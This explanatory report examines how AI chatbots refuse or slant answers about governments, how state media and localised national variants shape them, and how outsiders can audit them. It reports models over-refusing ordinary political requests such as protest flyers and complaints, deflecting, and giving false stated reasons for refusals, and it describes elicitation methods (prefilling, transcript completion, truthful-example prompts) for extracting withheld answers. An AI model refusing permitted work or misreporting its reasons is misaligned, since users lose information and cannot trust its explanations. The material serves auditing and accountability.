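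Answers to the opinion questions suggest that the American models did not favour the governments they declined to criticise. Whenever Llama gave an opinion on whether to support an authority in a restrictive country, it answered no, nearly always citing human rights. But it also often said there were no good reasons to join a protest against such authorities. Across all ten models, the reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, compared with 12% in permissive countries. By contrast, all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable.

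The Board uses the term "censorship-by-proxy" for what happens when a model carries one country's illegitimate speech restrictions to users elsewhere, whether or not anyone intended it. The term implies more than the Board found. Without evidence that a state required the refusals, they are information suppression rather than censorship. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes that nobody knows exactly why the models behave this way and that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects.

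### How state media gets into foreign models

A government can influence a foreign model without contacting its developer, by controlling what the press at home publishes. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six studies of this influence. Five focus on China, where the state scripts some news articles and co-ordinates others.

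The first study searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for five-word sequences that also appeared in state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Some of these pages may only quote an official statement. The share rose as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and a model presumably learns about Xi Jinping mostly from documents that mention him.

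Companies could have filtered this text out before training their commercial models. To check whether they had, Waight and colleagues gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and asked for the rest. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases. They did no better, and sometimes worse, with phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages, so they had evidently been trained on the official text too.

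The third study was an experiment, so it gives the best evidence of cause and effect. The team continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, the new model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account, gives an example. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the retrained one described China as a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

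The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, because the model breaks text in those languages into some of the same fragments. So a government's articles can change the answers given to people who can't read those articles.

But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary training. As Good Authority notes, the most recently added documents tend to influence a model more. The 6,400 articles were added last and on their own, while in normal pretraining such articles are scattered among millions of others. The experiment does show which way state media shifts a model, and that a modest amount can be enough to shift it under favourable conditions.

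The fourth and fifth studies tested whether commercial models show the same tendency. The researchers put the same questions to GPT and Claude models in Chinese and in English. Nine human annotators, who did not know which language each answer came from, rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Questions that real users had asked chatbots produced the same pattern. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

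State media is a likely reason for the difference but not the only possible one. Censors also delete content, and internet users who fear punishment write cautiously, so the Chinese text that a model learns from would be skewed even if a developer removed every state media article.

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press there was little difference, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Chinese, but it is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much is available online in their languages.

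### The 2026 rerun

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, by which time the companies had essentially retired the models it tested, so the researchers repeated the work on current ones. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The team asked each model 828 political questions about six countries in both languages, then machine-translated the answers so that six judge models could compare each pair in a single language. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when it answered in Chinese. The 37-country result also held when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

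DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. They described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's own phrase, and the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". When the researchers compared the models in the same language, V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both Chinese and English, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. A test that only compares a model's answers across languages would miss a model that gives the official account in all of them.

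Unlike the original audit, the rerun drops any question that the model refused in either language. In the original, a refusal usually lost to a substantive answer, so refusing in English could make the Chinese answer look more favourable. Dropping these questions makes the comparison cleaner but removes a lot of evidence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and V4 Pro 22.5%, often citing a policy of non-interference when the question was about a leader outside China.

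State media can also reach users after training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of AI systems' citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. The systems cited state outlets roughly in proportion to their share of news traffic, but cited commercial outlets of similar size at only 0.61 times the rate expected from their traffic. This may be because commercial sites are more likely to charge for access or block AI companies' software, which would give free government news sites an advantage without anyone deliberately favouring them.

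### What could explain the refusals

Training data can explain slanted answers better than it can explain refusals. It is probably not the main cause of the gap that the Oversight Board found, because models that learned from much the same public web behaved differently. Grok 4 Fast had no gap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 43 points, and even Google's two models differed. The Oversight Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and that post-training explains the more consistent ones.

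A model's training data and its safety training could together lead it to refuse to write a rude limerick about Thailand's king. English-language articles about the king often mention people who went to prison for insulting him. If a developer then teaches the model not to help with crimes, the model may treat the limerick as one. All six developers in the study tell their users to obey local law, so this could happen without any of them having thought about Thailand.

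Concern for users' safety is another explanation, and in some cases a reasonable one. A person who distributes a flyer against the crown prince in Riyadh could go to prison. If this concern explains the refusals, models should refuse flyers more often than limericks, as most did, and mention the danger, as many did. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdogan, even though Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five flyers about Taiwan's president, although refusing those protects nobody. Even where the danger is real, a model could write the flyer with a warning and let the user decide.

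A censor worried about protest would also restrict flyers more than limericks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The paper links this to earlier findings that China's censors care more about collective action than about criticism. But American models in the Board's test were also more cautious with flyers, so this pattern alone can't show that a model learned a state's priorities.

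A rule against attacking named people should protect Trump as well as Xi and leave offices and institutions open to criticism. Responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro stated that the models had such a rule, but both models then broke it for Western leaders. Noels and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards protecting Western politicians, in an earlier Gemini model with its default safety filters on. The Board turned the filters off, so a user of Google's app might see more even treatment. The Board could have tested for a rule on named people by comparing its four kinds of target, but it left that analysis for later.

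If a company were restricting criticism to please a government, its model's refusals should follow its commercial interests. To stay on good terms with Thailand, a company would mainly need to restrict its service there, where the government could block it. It would have little reason to protect the king of Cambodia from an English speaker who might be anywhere, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama refused every flyer about him. DeepSeek is the exception, because Chinese law requires it to restrict political content. The American models' refusals are more likely an accident of training, though a company could also have trained its model to avoid legal trouble in general without any government asking.

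The companies' published policies explain some of the differences between models, but none that would justify treating Xi and Trump differently. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, which fits Claude's reluctance to give opinions, while xAI says it tries to maximise users' control, which fits Grok's readiness to give them.

In *Chilling Political Dissent*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (a Washington think tank), Calvert (2026) accepts the Board's figures, including a refusal rate of 45% for China, but calls the cause an unresolved "black-box issue". Calvert contrasts the study with the US Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy, from the same month, on companies that secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons. Most of the Commission's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Board measured a real difference without finding anyone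 who had intended it.

Neither research team had evidence that could show whether a government had made a request. The Board saw only the models' answers, and it compared ten countries that differ in much more than their speech laws. Waight and colleagues' explanation doesn't require a government request. Good Authority says the researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence language models in this way.

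Researchers could use a few more prompts to narrow down the causes of the refusals. They could tell the model that the user lives in Brisbane, or ask for a limerick about the king of an invented country that jails people for mocking him. If the model refused to mock this king, it would be reacting to the idea of such a law, since no real government could have asked for him to be protected.

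## Does adapting models to local norms make state censorship easier?

The Oversight Board tested ordinary commercial models that no developer had adapted for Thailand or Saudi Arabia, and several of them still avoided criticising those countries' rulers. Information suppression therefore doesn't depend on localisation. Critics worry that localisation would make it easier for a state to obtain, and their argument has five premises:

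1. A developer can make a model behave differently for different countries.
2. Changing the behaviour is cheap.
3. A method that works for one topic works for any other.
4. A government that controls access to its market can ask for more.
5. Users cannot see the change.

### How well the evidence supports the premises

A model's behaviour can clearly depend on the country a request is about. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* varied the place name in requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

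Those figures concern the country a question is about. A national variant may also have to treat users differently depending on where they are. This is simpler because an online service can usually detect roughly where a request comes from.

Ball and Hackemann rate the computing needed to adapt a model as negligible to moderate for system prompts and filters, moderate to high for post-training, and very high for filtering pretraining data. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through post-training, so it can avoid filtering pretraining data. The experiments with thirty Taiwan examples and with steering vectors also suggest that a crude restriction takes few resources. Satisfying a demanding censor takes more. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's regulator expects 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. Those numbers are at least ten times the minimums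 in China's published standard.

The methods work for any topic, as Ball and Hackemann stress, but the results can be imprecise. In *What a Model Refuses*, the Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when asked in Chinese to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly classified them 95.2% of the time as ones that would not mobilise people. A ministry that asked only for a block on calls to protest might therefore get a chatbot that also refuses to draft complaints. That could hurt the ministry too, because governments learn about corruption and failing policies from complaints.

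Governments can certainly ask for more. Ball and Hackemann point to China, where a provider must accept censorship to reach customers. Democracies have some of the same power. Scribner (2026) writes in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that American states can already restrict who uses AI, what it does and where. It is much less certain that companies will agree, or that one concession leads to another. The best evidence on that comes from search engines and social media.

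An individual user is unlikely to notice a change. The Oversight Board writes that users may suspect government restrictions behind an answer without being able to confirm or rule them out. Restrictions are even harder to detect when a model deflects, meaning that it avoids helping without openly refusing. In *What a Model Refuses*, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. But a developer can make the fifth premise false by printing a notice in every restricted answer.

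### What localisation adds for a censor

Anyone who has a model's weights can already install restrictions, so localisation may add no technical ability. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the ways a government can obtain a language model. They don't recommend a single option, though their guidance draws on their own work on SEA-LION and on Switzerland's Apertus model. They point out that a government can tune an open model to add its own norms and constraints cheaply, and keep full control of the altered weights. A ministry could use the same method to make a chatbot flatter the monarchy, without any company's permission.

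This objection is convincing for open-weight models but less so for ChatGPT, because no government can alter its weights without OpenAI's help. A localised version could give a state influence over a more capable and better-known product than it could make itself. If a team has hired Emirati raters and built a classifier for sensitive local subjects to localise a model, a censor could also use them to help restrict those subjects.

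The larger change is institutional, because a company that makes a national variant needs staff who know the country and can adjust the model's answers. It also signs a contract with a ministry or a state-linked firm, which gives officials someone to call when they dislike an answer. If the company changes one answer, officials can cite that change when they ask for the next. Once the government is a customer, its demands might arrive in a list of faults to fix instead of going to a lawyer who can ignore them.

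Lu and colleagues observe that the details of governments' contracts with AI companies are often undisclosed, so the public may not find out what governments are entitled to demand. But there is no public record of a government using a localisation contract to have a political answer changed, so the institutional argument is an inference from how companies and their customers usually behave.

A closer relationship could also help a company refuse a government's demands. Its staff can cite published rules when an official asks for too much, and a government that has built its services around a model may be reluctant to lose it.

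### Google's two attempts at censored search

Google launched google.cn, a censored search engine for China, in January 2006. Google (2010) explained that it had thought the benefits of wider access to information outweighed its discomfort about removing some results. It had also promised to reconsider if restrictions made wider access impossible. In January 2010 it announced that it would stop censoring results, and acknowledged that it might have to close the site and its Chinese offices.

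Google said it made the decision because China had tried over the previous year to further limit free speech on the web, and because a cyberattack from China had targeted Google and more than 20 other American companies. According to Adweek's *Google Explains Redirection in China to Google.com.hk*, Google's investigation also found that outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human-rights activists. The first reason is only weak evidence that restrictions grow after a company complies, because Google did not list any new demands and the attack gave it a separate motive to leave.

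One good effect of Google's period of compliance was that the company told users when it had removed results. A commentator quoted by the free-expression group Index on Censorship said this openness had already influenced other search engines in China.

In March 2010 Google began redirecting mainland Chinese users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Officials threatened to revoke its licence, and *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (Index on Censorship, 2010) reports that Google then replaced the automatic redirect with a page containing a link to the Hong Kong site. China renewed the licence that July. The state's network filters still blocked sensitive searches from the mainland, so Google's refusal to censor meant that the government did it instead.

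In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing another censored search service for China, called Dragonfly. Employees protested, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project. A company can evidently abandon a public refusal to censor, and its employees can sometimes persuade it to return to that position.

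Dragonfly was also large enough that many people could object or talk to reporters. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that more than 100 people had worked on it at one point. Changing a few answers in an existing national chatbot would take a much smaller team, whose members might see only another batch of training examples rather than a whole new product to protest against.

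### Blocking posts in one country

When a government demands that a social network remove a post, the network can hide it only in that country. Twitter introduced this option in 2012. It protects readers abroad, but it also makes each demand easier to accept. Twitter's transparency reports list a few dozen legal removal demands in 2012 and more than 43,000 in the first half of 2021. Country blocking can't explain all of that growth, since Twitter also gained users and more governments took notice of it. Japan, a democracy, sent more of the 2021 demands than any other country.

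Companies also developed ways to resist. The Oversight Board describes policies for challenging orders that conflict with human rights law, some of them developed through the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies together with rights groups. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests. In 2024, on the Board's recommendation, Meta began telling users when it had removed their post because of a government request. Twitter had introduced country-specific blocking twelve years earlier, so AI companies could save a lot of time by adopting the safeguards together with the blocking.

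### Turkey's action against Grok

In July 2025 Turkey used the same kind of blocking against the chatbot Grok, which answers some questions publicly on X. After a filter change removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics, Grok produced vulgar remarks about President Erdogan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a court blocked some of Grok's content on 9 July and that prosecutors opened an investigation. The block was Turkey's first such ban on an AI tool's output.

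Cyber-law scholar Yaman Akdeniz put the number of posts at about 50, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). X deleted some of them and hid others only in Turkey, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. A later court order covered Grok's entire X account, but X had not enforced it when bianet reported.

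Turkey's demands grew from particular posts to a whole account, and X carried out only some of them. xAI reversed the change to Grok's filters, but Grok had also been praising Hitler that week, so the reversal may have had little to do with Turkey. Eight months later, in the Oversight Board's tests, Grok 4 Fast wrote every protest flyer about Erdogan that it was asked for and gave 60 opinions on Turkish leaders and institutions, none of them favourable. The Board tested Grok through a cloud service, and it may behave differently on X, but the results are some evidence that Turkey's pressure affected the posts and not the model.

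Turkey had no national version of Grok to adjust, so it had to use courts and prosecutors, and journalists and campaigners found out. With a Turkish version and a contract, officials might have been able to ask privately for changes to the answers.

### What might happen if companies refused to localise

OpenAI defends localisation by saying that governments consistently ask for it and that only a few countries can build the most advanced models themselves. If companies refused, some governments might ban their chatbots or steer citizens towards a more restrictive domestic model, both of which have happened in China.

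Other countries may not follow China. Turkey blocked Grok's posts without banning the chatbot, and OpenAI will continue to offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE alongside any government version. If OpenAI refused to make the government version, Emiratis might still have the ordinary one. The writer Issandr Amrani, commenting on Albergotti's report, found it odd that the UAE wasn't relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The UAE probably wants OpenAI's model because it is better, which gives OpenAI some power to set conditions. The mild English system prompt for Jais also suggests that a domestic model might not be more restrictive.

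Localisation could limit how far censorship spreads. Ball and Hackemann warn that companies may apply the strictest country's rules to all users because separate versions are expensive and complicated. A cheap national variant would remove that incentive. Suzor objects that restrictive laws in one country are linked to limits on people's rights everywhere. If developers confined Thailand's restrictions to a Thai version, Australians could get a full answer about the Thai king, but Thais still could not, and the restrictions on them might become more thorough.

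Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media. Models' answers are unpredictable, users can get around restrictions, and dissidents could share uncensored models small enough to run on a phone. Albergotti is probably right about determined users. But *What a Model Refuses* cites the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who found that censorship can work by making information inconvenient to reach, so that many people give up even if others reach it.

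### Which local laws deserve to be followed

A general promise to respect local law covers laws that protect rulers as well as the many laws that have nothing to do with censorship, such as Abu Dhabi's food rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 7* (2024) describes severe limits on speech and assembly in the UAE's criminal code. Article 178, for example, prohibits sending government "information" to any organisation without a licence. A chatbot that applied that rule broadly could tell users very little about their government.

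The Oversight Board uses international human rights law to separate acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones. Food and data-protection rules would generally pass this test, but a ban on criticising a president would not, because the UN Human Rights Committee considers laws that penalise criticism of the government incompatible with freedom of expression. The test makes it fairly clear which laws are illegitimate. Under the UN's principles for business, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when other requirements conflict with them, but they may still have to choose between users' rights and access to a market.

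Pressure on speech can be informal. In June 2022 Al Roeya, a newspaper owned by a UAE deputy prime minister's firm, sacked most of its employees for reporting on public anger about energy prices, according to the AI Now Institute. An investor or major customer could put similar pressure on an AI company. OpenAI promises to mark omissions made "due to legal requirements", which might not cover an informal request. The Oversight Board asks companies to tell users about informal government pressure and company policy as well.

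### One question under three designs

Defenders of localisation can also argue that if users are told an answer leaves something out, they are free to look elsewhere. Suppose a country bans criticism of its king, and a resident asks a chatbot about the king's human rights record. A complete answer would include four facts: he gave women the vote, he freed 300 prisoners last year, his courts jailed 40 journalists, and UN investigators found that his police tortured detainees.

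| Design | What the chatbot writes | Facts learned | What the user knows about the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced block | It cannot answer because the law forbids criticism of the king | None | The law prevented an answer |
| Tuned variant with notices | The vote and the releases, plus a notice that the law required it to omit material on the treatment of journalists and detainees | Two | What kind of information is missing, and why |
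| Tuned variant without notices | The vote and the releases | Two | Nothing |

The two variants provide the same facts, but their users may draw opposite conclusions. Without the notice, the resident would probably decide that the king has a good record, and would be more misled than before asking. With it, the resident learns that unfavourable information exists and roughly what to search for. The announced block provides no facts about the king, but at least it doesn't give a one-sided picture.

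The defenders are right that notices make a large difference, provided people read them and can look elsewhere. If only one reader in ten follows up, the other nine have only two flattering facts and a vague warning. In a country that blocks foreign news sites or monitors searches, the tenth may not try either. For people who rarely check, the announced block might be better than a partial answer.

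Notices are also easier to attach to a block, because the filter that stops the question can display the notice every time. A tuned variant has to detect what it is leaving out, and it may fail to do so when training has spread a restriction to subjects nobody chose to restrict. If the company doesn't know about these omissions, it can't announce them either.

A company that has built the version with notices has done nearly all the work needed to build one without them. The government would only have to ask it to remove the notices. OpenAI's rules do not require notices in a version that a government operates itself.

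## How could outsiders detect or limit censorship in a national variant?

Even if a national variant doesn't notify users of omissions, an outsider can look for them by asking the same questions of the variant and its parent, the global model that the developer adapted. The two models share their original pretraining, so consistent differences between their answers probably come from the adaptation.

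### Comparing a variant with its parent

Suppose a tester asks both models about the human rights record of the invented king, whose complete record has four important facts. The tester asks 60 times in English and 60 times in the local language, counts the refusals, and checks each answer for missing facts and false claims. The results might look like this:

| | Parent, English | Variant, English | Parent, local language | Variant, local language |
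|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Average number of the four facts included | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Answers with a false claim | 1 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 15 of 60 |

The refusals give almost no evidence of censorship. But in the local language, the variant leaves out 1.1 more facts per answer than its parent, compared with 0.2 more in English. The parent also does worse in the local language than in English, and the adaptation can't have caused that. Subtracting the English gap between the two models from the local-language gap leaves 0.9 facts per answer that the variant loses only in the local language.

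Poor training could also cause a variant to lose facts, so the tester should ask about a neighbouring country's king and about something uncontroversial, such as the country's rivers. If the variant also lacks facts about rivers, its local-language training is probably bad. If it omits facts only about its own king, a political cause is more likely.

The tester also needs to compare the variant with the right parent model. Seraj's parent is GPT-4.1, so a comparison with the latest ChatGPT would also pick up every change OpenAI has made since. The Oversight Board found that some global models already withhold criticism of repressive governments, so a variant can match its parent and still suppress information. The tester therefore needs an independent list of facts as well as the parent's answers.

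### How many repeats are enough

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of Wikipedia articles. It had not previously refused to repeat the article on anti-abortion movements, but when they made the same request another 100 times, it refused 75 times. It never refused to repeat the control article, on skilled workers.

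Asking a single question five times is seldom enough to show that two models differ. Suppose the variant refuses four times out of five and the parent once. If those ten answers were divided at random, five to each model, the split would be at least that uneven 21% of the time (52 of 252 possible divisions), so the difference could easily be chance. The Oversight Board also used five repeats, but its main finding combines nearly 4,000 answers. Its results for individual leaders, such as Gemini 3 Pro's three refusals out of five for Xi Jinping, are much less certain.

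A tester can estimate the number of repeats in advance. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two models' true refusal rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

repeats. If the parent refuses 10% of the time and the variant 30%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 59. A variant that refused 50% of the time would need only about 20 repeats, but one that refused 20% would need about 200.

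Repeating one question doesn't show how the models answer others, so a tester needs many questions. With 50 questions in three languages, the tester makes 150 comparisons, and seven or eight could look suspicious by chance even if the models were identical. The tester can check these by asking the suspicious questions again and counting only the new answers. Asking both models every question 60 times in each language takes 18,000 answers in the first round alone, which is manageable through a programming interface but not by typing into an app.

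### Finding refusals that nobody thought to test for

Rather than write a list of questions, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that gets a model to suggest the topics itself. It relies on prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer so that the model continues from there. The program works in a loop:

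1. It asks about "a sensitive topic" and prefills the start of a list of forbidden topics, which the model then continues.
2. It takes the first ten items and drops any that repeat earlier ones.
3. It has the model write six requests about each remaining item and then answer them. If the model declines at least half the time, the item counts as refused.
4. It picks a refused item at random and starts the next round from there.

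The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. With 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse, according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics revealed 28 and took fewer prompts. But asking did not reveal the political restrictions of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, while the program found refusals on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and Covid-19.

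That result is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the same distilled model censored almost none of the questions that R1 censored. The program also counts a refusal to write the requests, which may explain part of the disagreement. The program is better for finding topics to investigate than for measuring how often a model refuses them.

The uncompressed 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1 1776 refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics, but a copy compressed to save computing power refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed copy, and Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025. An audit therefore has to test the copy that people use, as it does when different hosts run copies of a model.

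Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify the cause of a refusal. A developer may have trained it deliberately, or the model may have generalised from something else. Running the method on both the variant and its parent would at least show which refusals the adaptation added. However, the method needs prefilling, which Anthropic's API offered at the time but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not. It also looks only for refusals, so it would miss a model that answers fluently with the official account.

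Outsiders could look for censorship with a crosscoder, which compares two models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces a version that reserves some features for each model, which makes differences easier to find but produces more false alarms. The paper reports features linked to the Chinese government and one in Llama that promotes American exceptionalism, so the method can detect a slant from either country. But it needs both models' weights, and for a variant of ChatGPT only OpenAI could provide them.

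### Recovering facts that a model holds back

A model that omits a fact may be suppressing it or may never have learned it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested ways to tell the two cases apart. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects that are sensitive in China and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten of these to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test. GPT-4.1 mini supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, and another model checked those facts.

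Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if more of the model's answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B, facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| An instruction to be honest or neutral | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| 16 truthful answers on other subjects placed before the question | 85.9% | 49.7% |
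| Completing a transcript outside the chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Further training on honesty in general | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The added examples and training data did not cover the sensitive subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the models. Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. With the 16 truthful answers, the share of facts included in the answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528 rose from 26.1% to 92.0%. None of the methods removed every false answer.

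The transcript method might lead the model to make false accusations against China. The text describes a censored Chinese AI that has just refused, then asks the model to continue as an "unbiased AI", which invites it to play a critic of China. Checking the output against the list of facts catches statements that contradict the list, but may miss other inventions.

An ordinary user of a closed national variant could try the truthful examples, which require only a long message. The other successful methods require the weights or an interface that accepts text outside the chat format. If the variant states a previously omitted fact after seeing the examples, the tester knows it had learned that fact. If it still omits the fact, the tester can ask the parent model, whose knowledge the variant probably inherited.

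### Why a model's explanation is not evidence

Asking a variant whether its own answer is inaccurate or incomplete is an unreliable way to detect censorship, though a model can help to check facts. Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements. It flagged 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B did better, especially when the researchers presented its answer as another model's work. In that case, it flagged 80.9% of untruthful answers and only 8.3% of truthful ones.

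The reasons a model gives for refusing are text it has learned to produce when it refuses, and they may not describe what caused the refusal. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat Wikipedia's article on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing the text's "extraordinary length and complexity", yet Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer article. It also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. A tester can check such explanations by changing the supposed cause. When Dai and colleagues shortened articles that GPT-4.1 had called too long, it still refused some of them, again citing length.

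### Why one audit is not enough

A developer can change a model the day after an audit, so Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which repeats the same test every two weeks with 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. In the summer of 2025 it tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's separate content filter. The refusal rates of all the models changed over time.

Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals of articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals of articles about abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, the week Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. But the abortion figure represents only two articles, and the researchers say they can only speculate about a link with the bill. Monitoring can show roughly when a variant changed, which helps journalists look for a cause,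 but it can't establish the cause.

### Four rules for companies

Tests can reveal missing facts, but only a company or a government can disclose who asked for the omission. The Oversight Board therefore proposes several duties for AI companies. Each depends on co-operation, and a government could obstruct all of them.

| Rule | Who would have to grant access | How a government could prevent it |
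|---|---|---|
| Publish government requests that affect answers | The developer, which receives the requests | Require secrecy, or apply pressure informally |
| Tell users which law caused an omission | The operator of the service | Ban the notice, or operate the service itself |
| Review the effects on human rights before release | The developer, by letting reviewers test the variant and its parent | Keep the variant confidential, or ask for changes after the review |
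| Document restrictions for companies that build on the model | The developer, then each company that modifies the model | Classify the instructions or the training examples |

The Board bases these duties on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Principle 23 covers conflicts between human rights and other demands. Principle 19 extends companies' responsibility to harm linked to them through a business relationship, which would include what a ministry or a customer does with a developer's model. The Board also wants companies to publish policies for handling demands that violate human rights law, and cites the Global Network Initiative's guidelines as an example from social media. The UN principles are not a treaty, and the Initiative's guidelines commit only the companies that join.

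Social networks already report government requests to remove content, but AI companies mostly report requests for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account information and similar data in the first half of 2026, and 146 for the content of users' accounts. It gives no worldwide count of requests to change or restrict answers. Anthropic also reports requests for user data.

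OpenAI discloses orders to remove illegal content in the European Union because the Digital Services Act requires it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the company received none that year. That count covers only legally binding orders, so it doesn't rule out informal pressure. OpenAI could probably count requests elsewhere too, since its portal for authorities has a "Content Removal" section. The Board wants disclosure to cover training as well, which matters because a request that a company accepts before release leaves no deleted answer for anyone to find.

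Notices to users are still mainly a promise. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* commits the company to marking legally required omissions, but a notice could cite "legal requirements" without naming the law. The Board asks that notices name the country and the specific restriction, which would let users look up the law and challenge it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* is vaguer. It lists blocking search results as a possible action, but says only that OpenAI "may notify" people when it acts against their content or activity.

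No company appears to have published a human rights review of a national variant. Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude mention human rights, but neither is a review of a particular product. A useful review would include a comparison of the variant with its parent model, using questions chosen by people the government doesn't control. It would need to be repeated after each update.

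Documentation is the easiest of the four to start, because developers already publish technical descriptions of their models. The developers of Jais even published its system prompt. Rakuten didn't disclose which model it had built on, so its customers couldn't look up that model's restrictions.

### Variants that only a government can use

All the tests need someone who can question the variant. If the UAE's government runs its own ChatGPT for officials, outsiders can't compare its answers with another model's. They could study letters or speeches that officials wrote with its help, but they couldn't tell whether the model or the officials had left something out.

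OpenAI would be in the best position to check for censorship. It could require in the contract that an independent group test the model before release and after every update, and it could publish the results even if the questions stayed secret. If the government refused, OpenAI would have to decide whether to give up the contract. If the government held the weights, it could alter the model after it passed the test.

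Seraj would be easier to check because its intended customers include schools and media companies. Any of them could ask Seraj and GPT-4.1 the same 50 questions, if their contract allows testing and OpenAI still offers the older model.
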